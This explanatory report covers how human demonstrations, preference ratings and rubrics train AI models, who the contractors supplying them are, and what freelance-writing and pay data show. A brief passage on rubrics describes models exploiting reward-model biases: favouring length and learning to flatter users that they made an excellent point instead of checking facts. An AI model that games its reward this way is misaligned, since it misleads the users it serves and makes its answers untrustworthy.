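# Who supplies human feedback and demonstrations for AI training as paid writing work shrinks

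## How people's writing and judgements are used to train AI models

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or truthfully. Developers train it to do so in a second phase, called post-training, for which they have relied heavily on people. Some people write example answers for the model to imitate. Others judge which of the model's own answers are better, and training a model on those judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

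Much of this work is editorial. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Gretel Kahn observes that the job advertisements ask for people who can judge whether a text is clear, accurate and natural, and that some explicitly ask for journalists and editors. Generative AI may be reducing the ordinary paid work in which people learn these skills, and so shrinking the supply of skilled people whom AI developers still hire.

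### One prompt, step by step

Suppose the prompt is to write a short notice that the town library will close for a week. A person writes a good one, called a demonstration, with the dates, the reason and a place to return books in the meantime. The developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each successive word of the demonstration. After thousands of examples, the model tends to answer new prompts in the same way.

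Writing good answers is slow. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes much of the method's success to the fact that people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write one. So the developer now has the model produce two notices. Answer A gives the dates and the nearest open branch. Answer B is longer and warmer, but it promises a reopening party that nobody mentioned. A rater, the person judging, picks A. Records of such choices are called preference data. This choice shows only that the rater preferred A to B, so A may still be a poor notice.

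During training the model will write far more answers than anyone could afford to have people read. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into a prediction:

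P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If r(A) is 2.00 and r(B) is 0.61, the gap is 1.39, exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, and P is 1/1.25, or 80%. Rewards of 102.00 and 100.61 would give the same 80%, because P depends only on the gap. A reward on its own therefore does not measure quality.

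Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores A 1.39 higher than B, the penalty is 0.22 when the rater chooses A and 1.61 when the rater chooses B. The unexpected choice also pushes the model's estimate of the gap four times as hard as the expected one. This helps if the rater noticed something the scores didn't reflect, but does harm if the rater clicked carelessly.

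In the last step, the language model writes new notices, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher. With enough of this training, the language model produces answers that the reward model overrates, so developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version trained only to imitate demonstrations. Nobody reads the answers at this stage. If the raters too readily favoured long or flattering answers, the reward model applies the same bias to every answer it scores.

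### InstructGPT and its forty contractors

OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and gave unusual detail about the people who supplied the training data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which sells training data.

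| Step | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12,725 | 11,295 contractors, 1,430 customers | demonstrations |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 contractors, 26,584 customers | rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | customers only | nothing |

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the contractors' rankings produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, ties included. The demonstrations were small by contrast, totalling about 620,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the length of a few long novels. The demonstrated answers averaged 38 tokens on prompts that contractors had written and 88 on customers' prompts. Even so, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which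 had 175 billion.

How did OpenAI choose these people? Ouyang and colleagues scored candidates on four things:

- how far they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how far they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers
- how well they wrote answers to a small set of delicate prompts
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

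The researchers screened raters on four criteria, none of which concerned a profession and only one of which involved writing. They set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two criteria and 6 out of 7 on the writing. The raters who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second, unscreened group from the same suppliers. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on. Their accuracy was 69.6% for raters whose data was not used in training, which is close to the rate at which one person agreed with another.

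Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model with the preferences of the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than with human values in general.

Developers have disclosed much less about the human feedback used to train later systems. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, reports that OpenAI gave no comparable information about its raters for GPT-4 or later work. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. Anyone who wants to know who does this work today has to rely on job advertisements, court filings and workers' own accounts.

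### Why developers turned to rubrics

A comparison records which answer won but not why. From the library example, a reward model might learn that raters dislike invented parties, or only that they like short notices. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that preference-based reward models tend to pick up on length, formatting and raters' personal quirks. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 report in The Verge by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field, gives the example of models that learn to tell users they have made an excellent point, which is much easier than learning to check facts against reliable sources. Using experts as judges helped less than developers had hoped, because the answers often came to sound more expert without becoming reliable.

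Training models in mathematics and programming largely avoids relying on anyone's taste, because a computer can check whether an answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. The model can try repeatedly and learn from the results. No program can test a legal brief or a magazine feature in this way, so developers instead use a rubric, a written checklist of criteria for one particular prompt.

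Gunjal and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, turn a rubric into a reward by dividing the weights of the criteria that an answer meets by the weights of all the criteria:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of each, and c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Another model usually does the checking. A rubric for the library notice, using their weights, might require that it give the correct dates (essential, 1.0), say where to return books (important, 0.7), stay under 80 words (optional, 0.3), and invent nothing (a pitfall to avoid, 0.9). A notice that meets every criterion except the second scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. One that invents a party but meets the other criteria scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. Whoever set the weights decided to penalize an invention only slightly more than an omission, and a newspaper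 editor might well have set them differently.

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 medical prompts and tested them on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained on scores that a judge model gave without a rubric reached 23.9%, one trained with the human-written rubrics reached 34.8%, and one trained to imitate expert answers reached 20.4%. The gap is wide, but the test used the same kind of rubric as the training, which favours the method. The experiment also did not include a reward model trained on human comparisons, so it is weaker evidence for abandoning comparisons than it first appears. Scale AI also has a commercial interest, since it sells this sort of data.

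Rubrics have also spread to work that can be tested automatically. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument that a check of the final answer would miss. However, Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the developer Cohere, told The Verge that reinforcement learning works poorly when several conflicting values have to coexist. A rubric's weighted sum still combines those values into one number.

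### What contractors now produce

People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. HealthBench contains nearly 50,000 criteria. Its rubric for a question about an unresponsive neighbour gives credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for 16 further points. People in the data industry say that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run, though they have an interest in giving a large figure. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would occupy about 500 people full-time for a year.

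Contractors also write ideal answers to prompts, which the industry calls golden outputs. These are demonstrations like the earlier ones, but they must now satisfy a detailed rubric. Some contractors then write out every step they took to reach the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model can imitate the reasoning as well as the result.

Models learn little from prompts they already handle well, so developers also pay for "stumpers", prompts that make the model fail. These have become harder to find. A linguistics expert told The Information (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*) that he could devise three or four a week against OpenAI's o3 model, but only one or two against GPT-5, released in summer 2025. This is one person's account, and OpenAI's models have advanced considerably since then.

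The most elaborate products are simulated workplaces. Some are copies of commercial software in which a model can practise clicking through a task. For others, a team of consultants or lawyers acts out a project at an invented company and writes the emails, meeting notes and forecasts that a real company would produce. A second team then writes tasks for the model to do in this simulated company, along with rubrics for grading them.

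Edwin Chen, who founded the data company Surge AI, told The Verge that the newer kinds of training data complement the older ones and that demand for all of them keeps rising. Vendors named software engineering as the largest field, followed by finance and consulting. Writers are hired too, and *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the notes to a Conversations with Tyler interview with the head of the data company Mercor, mentions poets who grade verse. Nobody has published what share of the work goes to writers.

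### From developer to vendor to contractor

Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta usually buy at least some of their human training data from vendors, which recruit the people who produce it. These vendors include Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake, a careers site for students that began selling training data in 2025. Investors and industry insiders guessed that developers would spend more than $10 billion on such data that year, with about five companies accounting for the vast majority. Developers can switch vendors quickly. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, rival developers took their business elsewhere, and demand at Handshake tripled overnight.

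Lambert describes a purchase of preference data in which the developer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. A contract of around $500,000 might run for six weeks, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality.

The vendor recruits the contractors. Fortune (2026) reported that applicants to Mercor submit a form and are interviewed by an AI system, and that staff then review the result. Mercor told the magazine that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, 80% of them in the United States. They have no set hours. Some work ten hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months, and pay varies widely. Contractors often know the developer only as "the client". The developer receives the finished text with the vendor's assurance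 about who wrote it.

This arrangement can fail in more than one place, so three questions need evidence. Is the supply of skilled writers and other professionals shrinking? Do contractors produce the work they deliver, or does a model secretly write it? Does professional skill change how a trained model behaves? How much each answer matters depends on the others. A shrinking profession doesn't threaten training if any careful person could judge answers equally well, and a vendor gains nothing by recruiting a novelist who submits a chatbot's writing.

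## What employment and job-posting data show about paid writing work

Paid writing work has shrunk most clearly on freelance platforms, where clients have commissioned far fewer short, routine texts, such as blog posts and web pages, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The evidence on journalists, authors and screenwriters is weaker because their industries had other troubles at the same time.

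Most of the research uses platforms such as Upwork, where a client posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the contract may last only a few days. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article by economists who studied Upwork, explains why such platforms should show the effects of AI early. A salaried job combines writing with meetings, emails and other duties that a model can't yet take over, and employers are slow to change it. A client who no longer needs a copywriter stops posting jobs. This flexibility also makes freelance data a poor guide to what happens to staff writers.

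### Difference-in-differences

Either ChatGPT or an economic slowdown could have caused a fall in writing jobs after November 2022, so researchers try to separate the two with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in work that ChatGPT can do with the change over the same months in work that it mostly can't, and attribute only the difference to ChatGPT.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, publish averages that allow anyone to redo the calculation. For every 100 writing jobs that clients posted in a typical country and week before ChatGPT, they posted about 61.3 afterwards. For every 100 jobs in a comparison group of data entry, audio and video work, they posted about 88.1. If writing had followed the comparison group, it would also have stood at 88.1:

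61.3 / 88.1 = 0.696

Clients therefore posted about 30% fewer writing jobs than expected, which agrees with the 30.37% that Demirci and colleagues estimate.

The 30% figure depends on the comparison group. Using the same averages, the fall is 22% relative to data entry alone and 34% relative to audio and video alone. A chatbot can do some data entry, so ChatGPT may have reduced that work too, which would make 30% too low.

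The method also assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if ChatGPT had not been released. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel before the release. Demirci and colleagues left social media marketing, search engine optimisation and statistical analysis out of their main comparison because demand for them was already following a different trend.

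### The first year after ChatGPT

Other researchers applied the method to different records. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked individual freelancers and their earnings. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted job posts into 116 narrow skills and classified each skill by whether a language model could replace it, assist with it or do neither.

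| Study | Platform and period | Sample | Comparison group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | 79,322 freelancers | freelancers in less affected occupations | writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less |
| Demirci and colleagues | undisclosed, July 2021 to July 2023 | 1.2 million posts | data entry, audio and video posts | 21% fewer posts for writing, software and engineering together; 30% fewer for writing |
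| Teutloff and colleagues | undisclosed, January 2021 to September 2023 | over 3 million posts | 45 skills that models hardly affect | 25% fewer posts for 12 skills that models can replace |

All these figures describe less than a year of ChatGPT, when it was far less capable than current models, so they are early effects.

Most of the 25% gap in the last row is growth that writers and translators missed, rather than work they lost. Clients posted only 7% fewer jobs in the 12 replaceable skills than before. The rest of the gap arose because demand for the unaffected skills grew, by roughly a quarter if the two figures are combined.

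Losses varied widely within the 12 skills. Posts for writing the "About Us" pages of company websites fell by 59% relative to the trend, posts for property descriptions and other real estate writing by 52%, and posts for translation between Western European languages by 23%. Teutloff and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated in jobs of one to three weeks. Meanwhile, posts for machine learning work rose by 24%, and posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

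*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) found a similar division in freelancers' work records up to October 2023. Translators lost work and earnings after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained both. When the researchers added eleven more freelance markets, those that relied heavily on producing text generally lost, and those that required more problem-solving generally gained.

### How 2% and 30% can both be right

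Hui and colleagues counted the jobs each freelancer got, while Demirci and colleagues counted the jobs clients posted. As few as a quarter of posts on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied led to a hire, so many posts could disappear without any freelancer losing a contract. Hui and colleagues' sample also excludes anyone who had closed their account by April 2023. If some writers quit, those who stayed had fewer competitors for the remaining jobs, although the published version of Demirci and colleagues' paper reports that competition among freelancers increased overall.

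The arithmetic also makes the 2% smaller than it should be. The average freelancer in the sample started a job only once every two or three months, so most of the monthly counts are zero. Percentages don't work well with zeros, so researchers usually transform the counts mathematically, which tends to produce a small number when many of the counts are zero.

Hui and colleagues also found that a writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level, and that writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Multiplying the two (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86) suggests that writers obtained about 14% fewer jobs in total. This rough estimate gives a better idea of the loss and brings the Upwork result much closer to the others.

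Hui and colleagues found no clear evidence that freelancers with higher past earnings, more past jobs, higher hourly rates or better ratings lost less than others. On several of these measures, the stronger freelancers appear to have lost more, though many of the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. One possible reason is that weaker writers using ChatGPT can now produce work close to that of better writers who charge more. Qiao and colleagues likewise found that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market than inexperienced ones.

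### Upwork since 2023

The newest figures suggest that demand for paid writing did not recover after clients had tried chatbots and seen the results. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report that researchers at OpenAI and Upwork published in November, compares the jobs posted on Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts on the platform overall. The report does not give either rate, so the size of the fall in posts is unknown.

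Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, content writing fell from 1.84% of all Upwork posts to 1.27%, a loss of nearly a third of its share. Professional and business writing fell from about 0.51% to 0.41%. In a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations, content writing made up 14.5% and professional and business writing 10.2%. People evidently still want a lot of text, but many now produce it themselves with a chatbot.

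This explanation does not fit every kind of work. Chin and colleagues found that 43 of 63 categories followed the expected pattern, in which work that was relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and less common work gained it. Web development lost almost two percentage points in the latest year, more than any other category, although it made up less than 0.5% of the ChatGPT conversations. Mobile development, video and animation, and corporate law all gained share.

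New work writing with AI did not make up for the lost writing work. Among job posts that mentioned AI skills or tools, or asked freelancers to improve AI output, the share seeking AI-generated written content fell between 2023 and 2025, while the share for video production and marketing campaigns rose.

Chin and colleagues have no comparison group, and they caution that their data can't establish how much ChatGPT replaced freelancers. Their employers also have interests in the subject. Upwork would presumably rather report that freelancing is thriving, so its figures on the decline of content writing are more believable than the report's optimistic remarks about larger and more varied projects.

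A similar pattern has appeared in Russia. Irina Ionina's *Злоба пера* (2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, describes research at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow which found that freelancers had become less active in text work, with no comparable fall in marketing or programming. Other employees are taking over routine writing, and employers increasingly expect the writers they do hire to have broader skills.

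### Whether clients still pay for skill

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested whether a market could lose its cheapest work and still reward its best writers. They used data on 49,610 Upwork workers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

For each quarter, they built a statistical model to predict how many contracts a worker would get, using four kinds of information: the worker's self-description, education and past employment, reputation on the platform, and hourly price. They fitted the model with all 16 combinations of the four and averaged how much each kind of information added to the prediction. They then used difference-in-differences to see whether those contributions changed more in occupations whose tasks a language model can speed up.

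Compared with an occupation that AI does not affect, demand in the most exposed occupation fell by 7.0% after ChatGPT's release, and by 9.6% in the last year of the data. The combined contribution of the three kinds of information about skill fell by 7.8%, and by 10.1% in the last year. Part of that decline is automatic, because these three contributions and that of price must add up to predicted demand, which was also falling. However, the contribution of price rose by 1.1% over the whole period and by 1.8% in the last year, which falling demand does not explain.

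In a second test, which is easier to interpret, Siddiq and Zhang split the workers into halves by how strongly their profiles had attracted clients before ChatGPT. The stronger half's advantage shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed occupation than in an unexposed one, and by 10.3% more in the last year of the period. Clients in exposed occupations also moved towards cheaper workers, by 7.9% in the last year, though the change over the whole period was too small to distinguish from chance.

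So skill still matters on Upwork, but less than it did, and the effect was still growing more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The study leaves out workers who closed their accounts before March 2026 and those who joined after 2022. More than half of its quarterly counts are zero, so its percentages may be too low for the same reason as the 2% estimate from Hui and colleagues. It also covers all freelance occupations, and the most exposed is translation rather than copywriting.

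Fabian Stephany of the University of Oxford is more optimistic about skilled freelancers. Stephany argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026) that people who sell standard services are struggling, while those who offer complex expertise adapt by using AI themselves. The two accounts are compatible if what matters is the type of work rather than a person's rank within it. For example, a client who finds a chatbot's product descriptions adequate has little reason to pay an excellent writer for better ones.

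### Jobs in publishing, film and news

Outside the platforms, the losses are large but harder to attribute to AI. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) puts the losses in US creative industries at more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of their jobs, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Every part of the digital arts industry that Politano examined was losing jobs, while in-person entertainment continued to grow. He considers this contrast perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence.

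However, these counts are by industry, and most people who work in film are not writers. Publishers' payrolls also include sales staff and accountants, and they leave out the many authors who are self-employed.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* puts the number of jobs for writers and authors in the United States at 151,200 in 2022, and the bureau's *Careers in Reading* gives 150,700 for 2023. O\*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends*, which draws on the bureau's data, gives a national figure of 135,400 for 2024, a fall of 10% in one year. The bureau produces these figures as starting points for ten-year projections rather than as an annual series, so revised estimates may account for some of the fall.

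The same sources report 49,800 jobs for reporters, news analysts and journalists in 2023 and project a fall of about 3% by 2033. They project 4% growth for writers and authors between 2024 and 2034. In its newer outlook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects little or no change in employment across all media and communication occupations between 2025 and 2035. It still expects about 88,500 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. The Bureau projects 1% growth for technical writers, who produce manuals and instructions. These are all forecasts, and employment may not hold steady.

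Surveys of writers add little on this point. *AI and the Writing Profession*, which presents a 2025 survey by the agency Gotham Ghostwriters, reports that writers who used AI saw greater productivity and higher income, while those who did not were pessimistic about the profession. This does not show that AI raised anyone's income, because business writers with corporate clients may both earn more and have more use for a chatbot than novelists do. The agency is repeating the survey, which should at least show how the answers have changed.

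### The case against blaming AI

ChatGPT arrived during an economic shift. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, which made investors less willing to fund young companies that were spending heavily on marketing. Many companies cut their advertising, so they needed less copy and bought less space in newspapers and magazines. Studios ordered fewer series as the streaming boom ended, and a strike then stopped most American screenwriters from working for nearly five months of 2023. Politano also points to consolidation in Hollywood, production moving abroad, and audiences leaving traditional media for social media creators. Newspapers and magazines had already been losing jobs for decades.

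Job advertisements provide some support for these explanations. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, examined 9.4 million advertisements from across the American economy and measured how many of the advertised tasks AI could speed up. This measure peaked in early 2022 and declined through 2023. The decline therefore seems to have begun before ChatGPT was available, which suggests that at least the early part had another cause.

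Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a shock only if it affects both groups equally. Higher interest rates probably reduced demand for many kinds of freelance work, and the comparison removes that shared decline. An advertising slump would reduce demand for copywriting more than for data entry, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT would wrongly include the difference.

Several findings make it unlikely that the slump explains everything:

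- Hui and colleagues found that writers and other freelancers had followed similar paths before ChatGPT's release and then separated sharply.
- They repeated the analysis for designers and illustrators after the release of image-generating models in the spring and summer of 2022, and found almost identical losses of 2.1% in jobs and 5.2% in earnings.
- Demirci and colleagues found larger falls in the kinds of work that people most often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT".
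- In the data of Siddiq and Zhang, the losses were largest in 2025 and early 2026, well after the rapid rise in interest rates had ended.

The image models are the most useful of these checks because they affected different people at a different time. But they appeared in the same year as ChatGPT, and companies that cut their marketing would have hired fewer designers as well as fewer writers.

Freelancers may also have left Upwork for other platforms, or for work that no platform records, including work for data vendors. Hui and colleagues can't see what people earn elsewhere, although they cite earlier research in which few freelancers used more than one platform. This is less of a problem for studies that count clients' posts, because a client's job remains when a writer leaves. But clients can move too, and Demirci and colleagues and Teutloff and colleagues don't name the platforms whose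 posts they counted, so readers can't check whether the jobs lost there reappeared on another site.

The evidence indicates that AI probably caused much of the decline in routine freelance writing. It is not enough to determine how much of the loss in film and publishing is due to AI.

### Copywriting, journalism, books and screenwriting

The strongest evidence covers short commercial texts: web pages, property descriptions, blog posts and product copy. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, demand for this work fell by around a quarter to a third compared with other freelance work, and by more than half for the most formulaic pieces. Demand has continued to fall since. Copyeditors and proofreaders are in the same position, since Hui et al. and Demirci et al. both grouped them with writers.

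Journalism is a small occupation that has been slowly declining since long before ChatGPT. The official projection is 3% fewer jobs by 2033, a modest loss compared with those in copywriting. None of the platform studies measures newsroom employment, but a reporter who supplemented a salary with corporate blog posts may have lost that second income.

There is very little data on book writing. The official category of writers and authors combines novelists with advertising copywriters, so its 10% fall in 2024 could have come entirely from either group. Screenwriters work in an industry that has lost nearly a third of its jobs, but the end of the streaming boom would have reduced their work even without AI.

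Some writing work is not clearly shrinking. The official outlook for technical writers is flat to slightly positive, and tens of thousands of media and communication jobs still open each year. Employers may also keep a writing job but change what it involves. Wang and colleagues attribute 39% of the decline in AI-exposed tasks since mid-2023 to employers redesigning similar jobs, which a count of jobs would not show.

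These data measure demand for paid writing, but AI developers depend on the supply of people who can write and judge writing well. A copywriter who loses half her clients is as skilled as before and has more reason to accept work from a data vendor, so the decline could make skilled contractors easier to recruit in the short run. The supply could shrink later if fewer people do enough paid writing to become good at it.

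## What job listings, contracts and lawsuits show about pay

Data vendors advertise most writing and editing work at $20 to $30 an hour. That is close to what they offer for general tasks that require no professional background, and a small fraction of what they offer lawyers and doctors. But the vendors' own totals suggest that many contractors get only a few hours of work a week.

### The size of the industry

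The consultancy Oxford Economics estimated in Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) that the American market for training data was worth between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion in 2024. It expects the market to grow by about 25% a year, to between $10.3 billion and $19.0 billion by 2030. The industry gave nearly 200,000 people in the United States a way to earn money in 2024, after adjusting for people who worked on several platforms, and directly supported another 9,000 full-time jobs.

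Scale AI published this report while contractors were suing it over their pay, and the report emphasizes that contractors value flexible hours. But its figures imply that the typical income is small. If all the market's money had gone to those 200,000 people, they would have averaged between $13,500 and $25,000 for the year. They presumably received less, because vendors also pay staff, keep a margin and buy some of the work abroad. In the accompanying survey, 94% of contractors had other professional or academic commitments and 16% were looking for a job.

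The estimate may already be out of date. With growth of 25%, the American market would have reached between $3.4 billion and $6.3 billion in 2025. That is well below the insiders' guess of more than $10 billion, but their guess was not limited to the United States.

Vendors are private companies and publish little about their revenue, but Mercor put its payouts at over $1.5 million a day in October 2025, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. That is about $550 million a year, and Mercor's customers must pay it more than that for the company to make a profit.

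Investors expect much more growth. Meta's investment in June 2025 valued Scale AI at over $29 billion, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. Mercor's valuation rose from $2 billion to $10 billion in the eight months to October 2025, according to the website AI Productivity. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, a column from February 2026, values Surge AI at $25 billion and Turing, a smaller vendor, at $2.2 billion. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told the columnist that he planned to expand his pool of about 30,000 contractors "by many orders of magnitude".

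### Advertised rates in late 2026

*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026), which collects openings from the vendors' own job boards, listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour, and typical rates ran from $35 to $150.

Writers are usually paid below that range. *AI content editor jobs*, from the vendor Mindrift, lists up to $30 an hour for English writers and similar pay for editors. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Writer Jobs (NOW HIRING)* (2026) gives an average of $24.29 in June 2026, with most writers between $18.51 and $27.88. *AI Training Specialist*, from the research platform Prolific, lists up to $25 for general work, so writing skill seems to add about $5 an hour at most. These vendors advertise for writing and editing rather than journalism, so a reporter would probably get the same rate as a copywriter.

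The best source on specialists' pay is PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which repeats rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements in October. AI Productivity, a weaker source, gives some of Mercor's rates secondhand.

| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling and comparison tasks for Meta | $16 | Business Insider |
| General AI training | up to $25 | Prolific |
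| Writing and editing | up to $30 | Mindrift |
| Social media marketing (video captions) | $45 | AI Productivity |
| Software engineering | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Poetry | $150 | AI Productivity |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatology | up to $250 | AI Productivity |
| Civil rights law | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

Some writing work pays better than the third row suggests. A recruiter promised a former freelance journalist copywriting jobs starting at $45 an hour, according to a feature in The Verge quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. The journalist had moved into content marketing for its stability, then found that AI had automated much of the work.

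Prolific's listings allow a cleaner comparison because the platform recruits general trainers and British lawyers in almost the same words, with the same short skills test. It offers the lawyers up to £100 an hour, more than four times the general rate. The main difference in requirements is that the lawyers must prove their professional experience.

Pay can depend as much on the vendor as on the profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the pay that vendors advertise for the same kind of work, using only jobs open to US residents. In a typical kind of work, the best-paying vendor offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, median advertised pay was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, so a professional at Volga Partners could earn less than a copywriter at Mindrift.

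Many of these figures are maximums, and none is what an average contractor earns. Contractors may also spend unpaid time on tests and training. In the US, they pay both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, about 15% of earnings.

Another problem with the $50 median is that it counts advertisements rather than people. Suppose one advertisement is for ten lawyers at $200 an hour and another is for 1,000 people to label videos at $20. The average advertised rate is $110, but the average contractor gets about $22. Vendors need far more generalists than dermatologists for some projects, so advertised rates probably overstate the typical contractor's pay. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) gives a much lower national average of $31 an hour for AI trainers, with a median between $25 and $33.

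### Musen and Nova

The best-documented pay cut was at Mercor in November 2025. For several months, the company had paid contractors $21 an hour for work on a project codenamed Musen. Business Insider, citing two workers, reported that more than 5,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Their tasks included ranking model outputs by quality. According to a Forbes video, they were training AI to identify people and products in short videos from Meta's apps. Mercor did not officially name the client, but workers were told it was Meta.

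The work was irregular even before the project ended. Mercor sometimes paused it, and contractors complained to Forbes that the company had cut their promised hours. Even so, managers had told contractors that the client was happy and that Musen would run until the end of the year.

Mercor told contractors on its Musen project that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) dates this to 11 November. Mercor soon offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. A contractor who worked on both told Business Insider that the tasks were the same and that workers had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to.

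Mercor justified the lower rate in its email by promising steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. After the 24% cut, a contractor would need to work 31% more hours to earn as much as before. Someone who had earned $420 for 20 hours a week on Musen would have to work just over 26 hours on Nova. Steadier work may help people whose hours kept changing, but the longer hours would leave them less time to look for a better job.

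A Mercor spokesperson called Business Insider's information inaccurate without saying which details were wrong, and said the company always makes clear its projects are temporary. Meta declined to comment. The account therefore depends on a few anonymous contractors, although they had emails supporting its main points, and two news organisations reported the same rate for Musen.

Another contractor told Business Insider of a case besides Nova in which Mercor replaced a project with a similar one that paid $10 an hour less. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed more than 500 data labellers as it shifted towards better-paid specialists. The following month, Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors.

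The shift to specialists has continued in 2026. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a platform that began by recruiting the public for academic surveys. It also reports that "data annotator" is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. The total amount of work can therefore grow while generalists lose projects and pay.

### How much work each contractor gets

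Mercor's public figures allow an estimate of its contractors' hours. In late 2025 the company said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, and Foody put its average rate at $95 an hour.

$1,500,000 / 30,000 = $50 per contractor per day

$50 / $95 = 0.53 hours

This comes to 32 minutes a day, or less than four hours a week. Mercor has grown since, but average hours would still be short with larger payouts. If it paid out $4 million a day at an average of $105 an hour, the same 30,000 people would each receive about $133 and work 1.3 hours a day.

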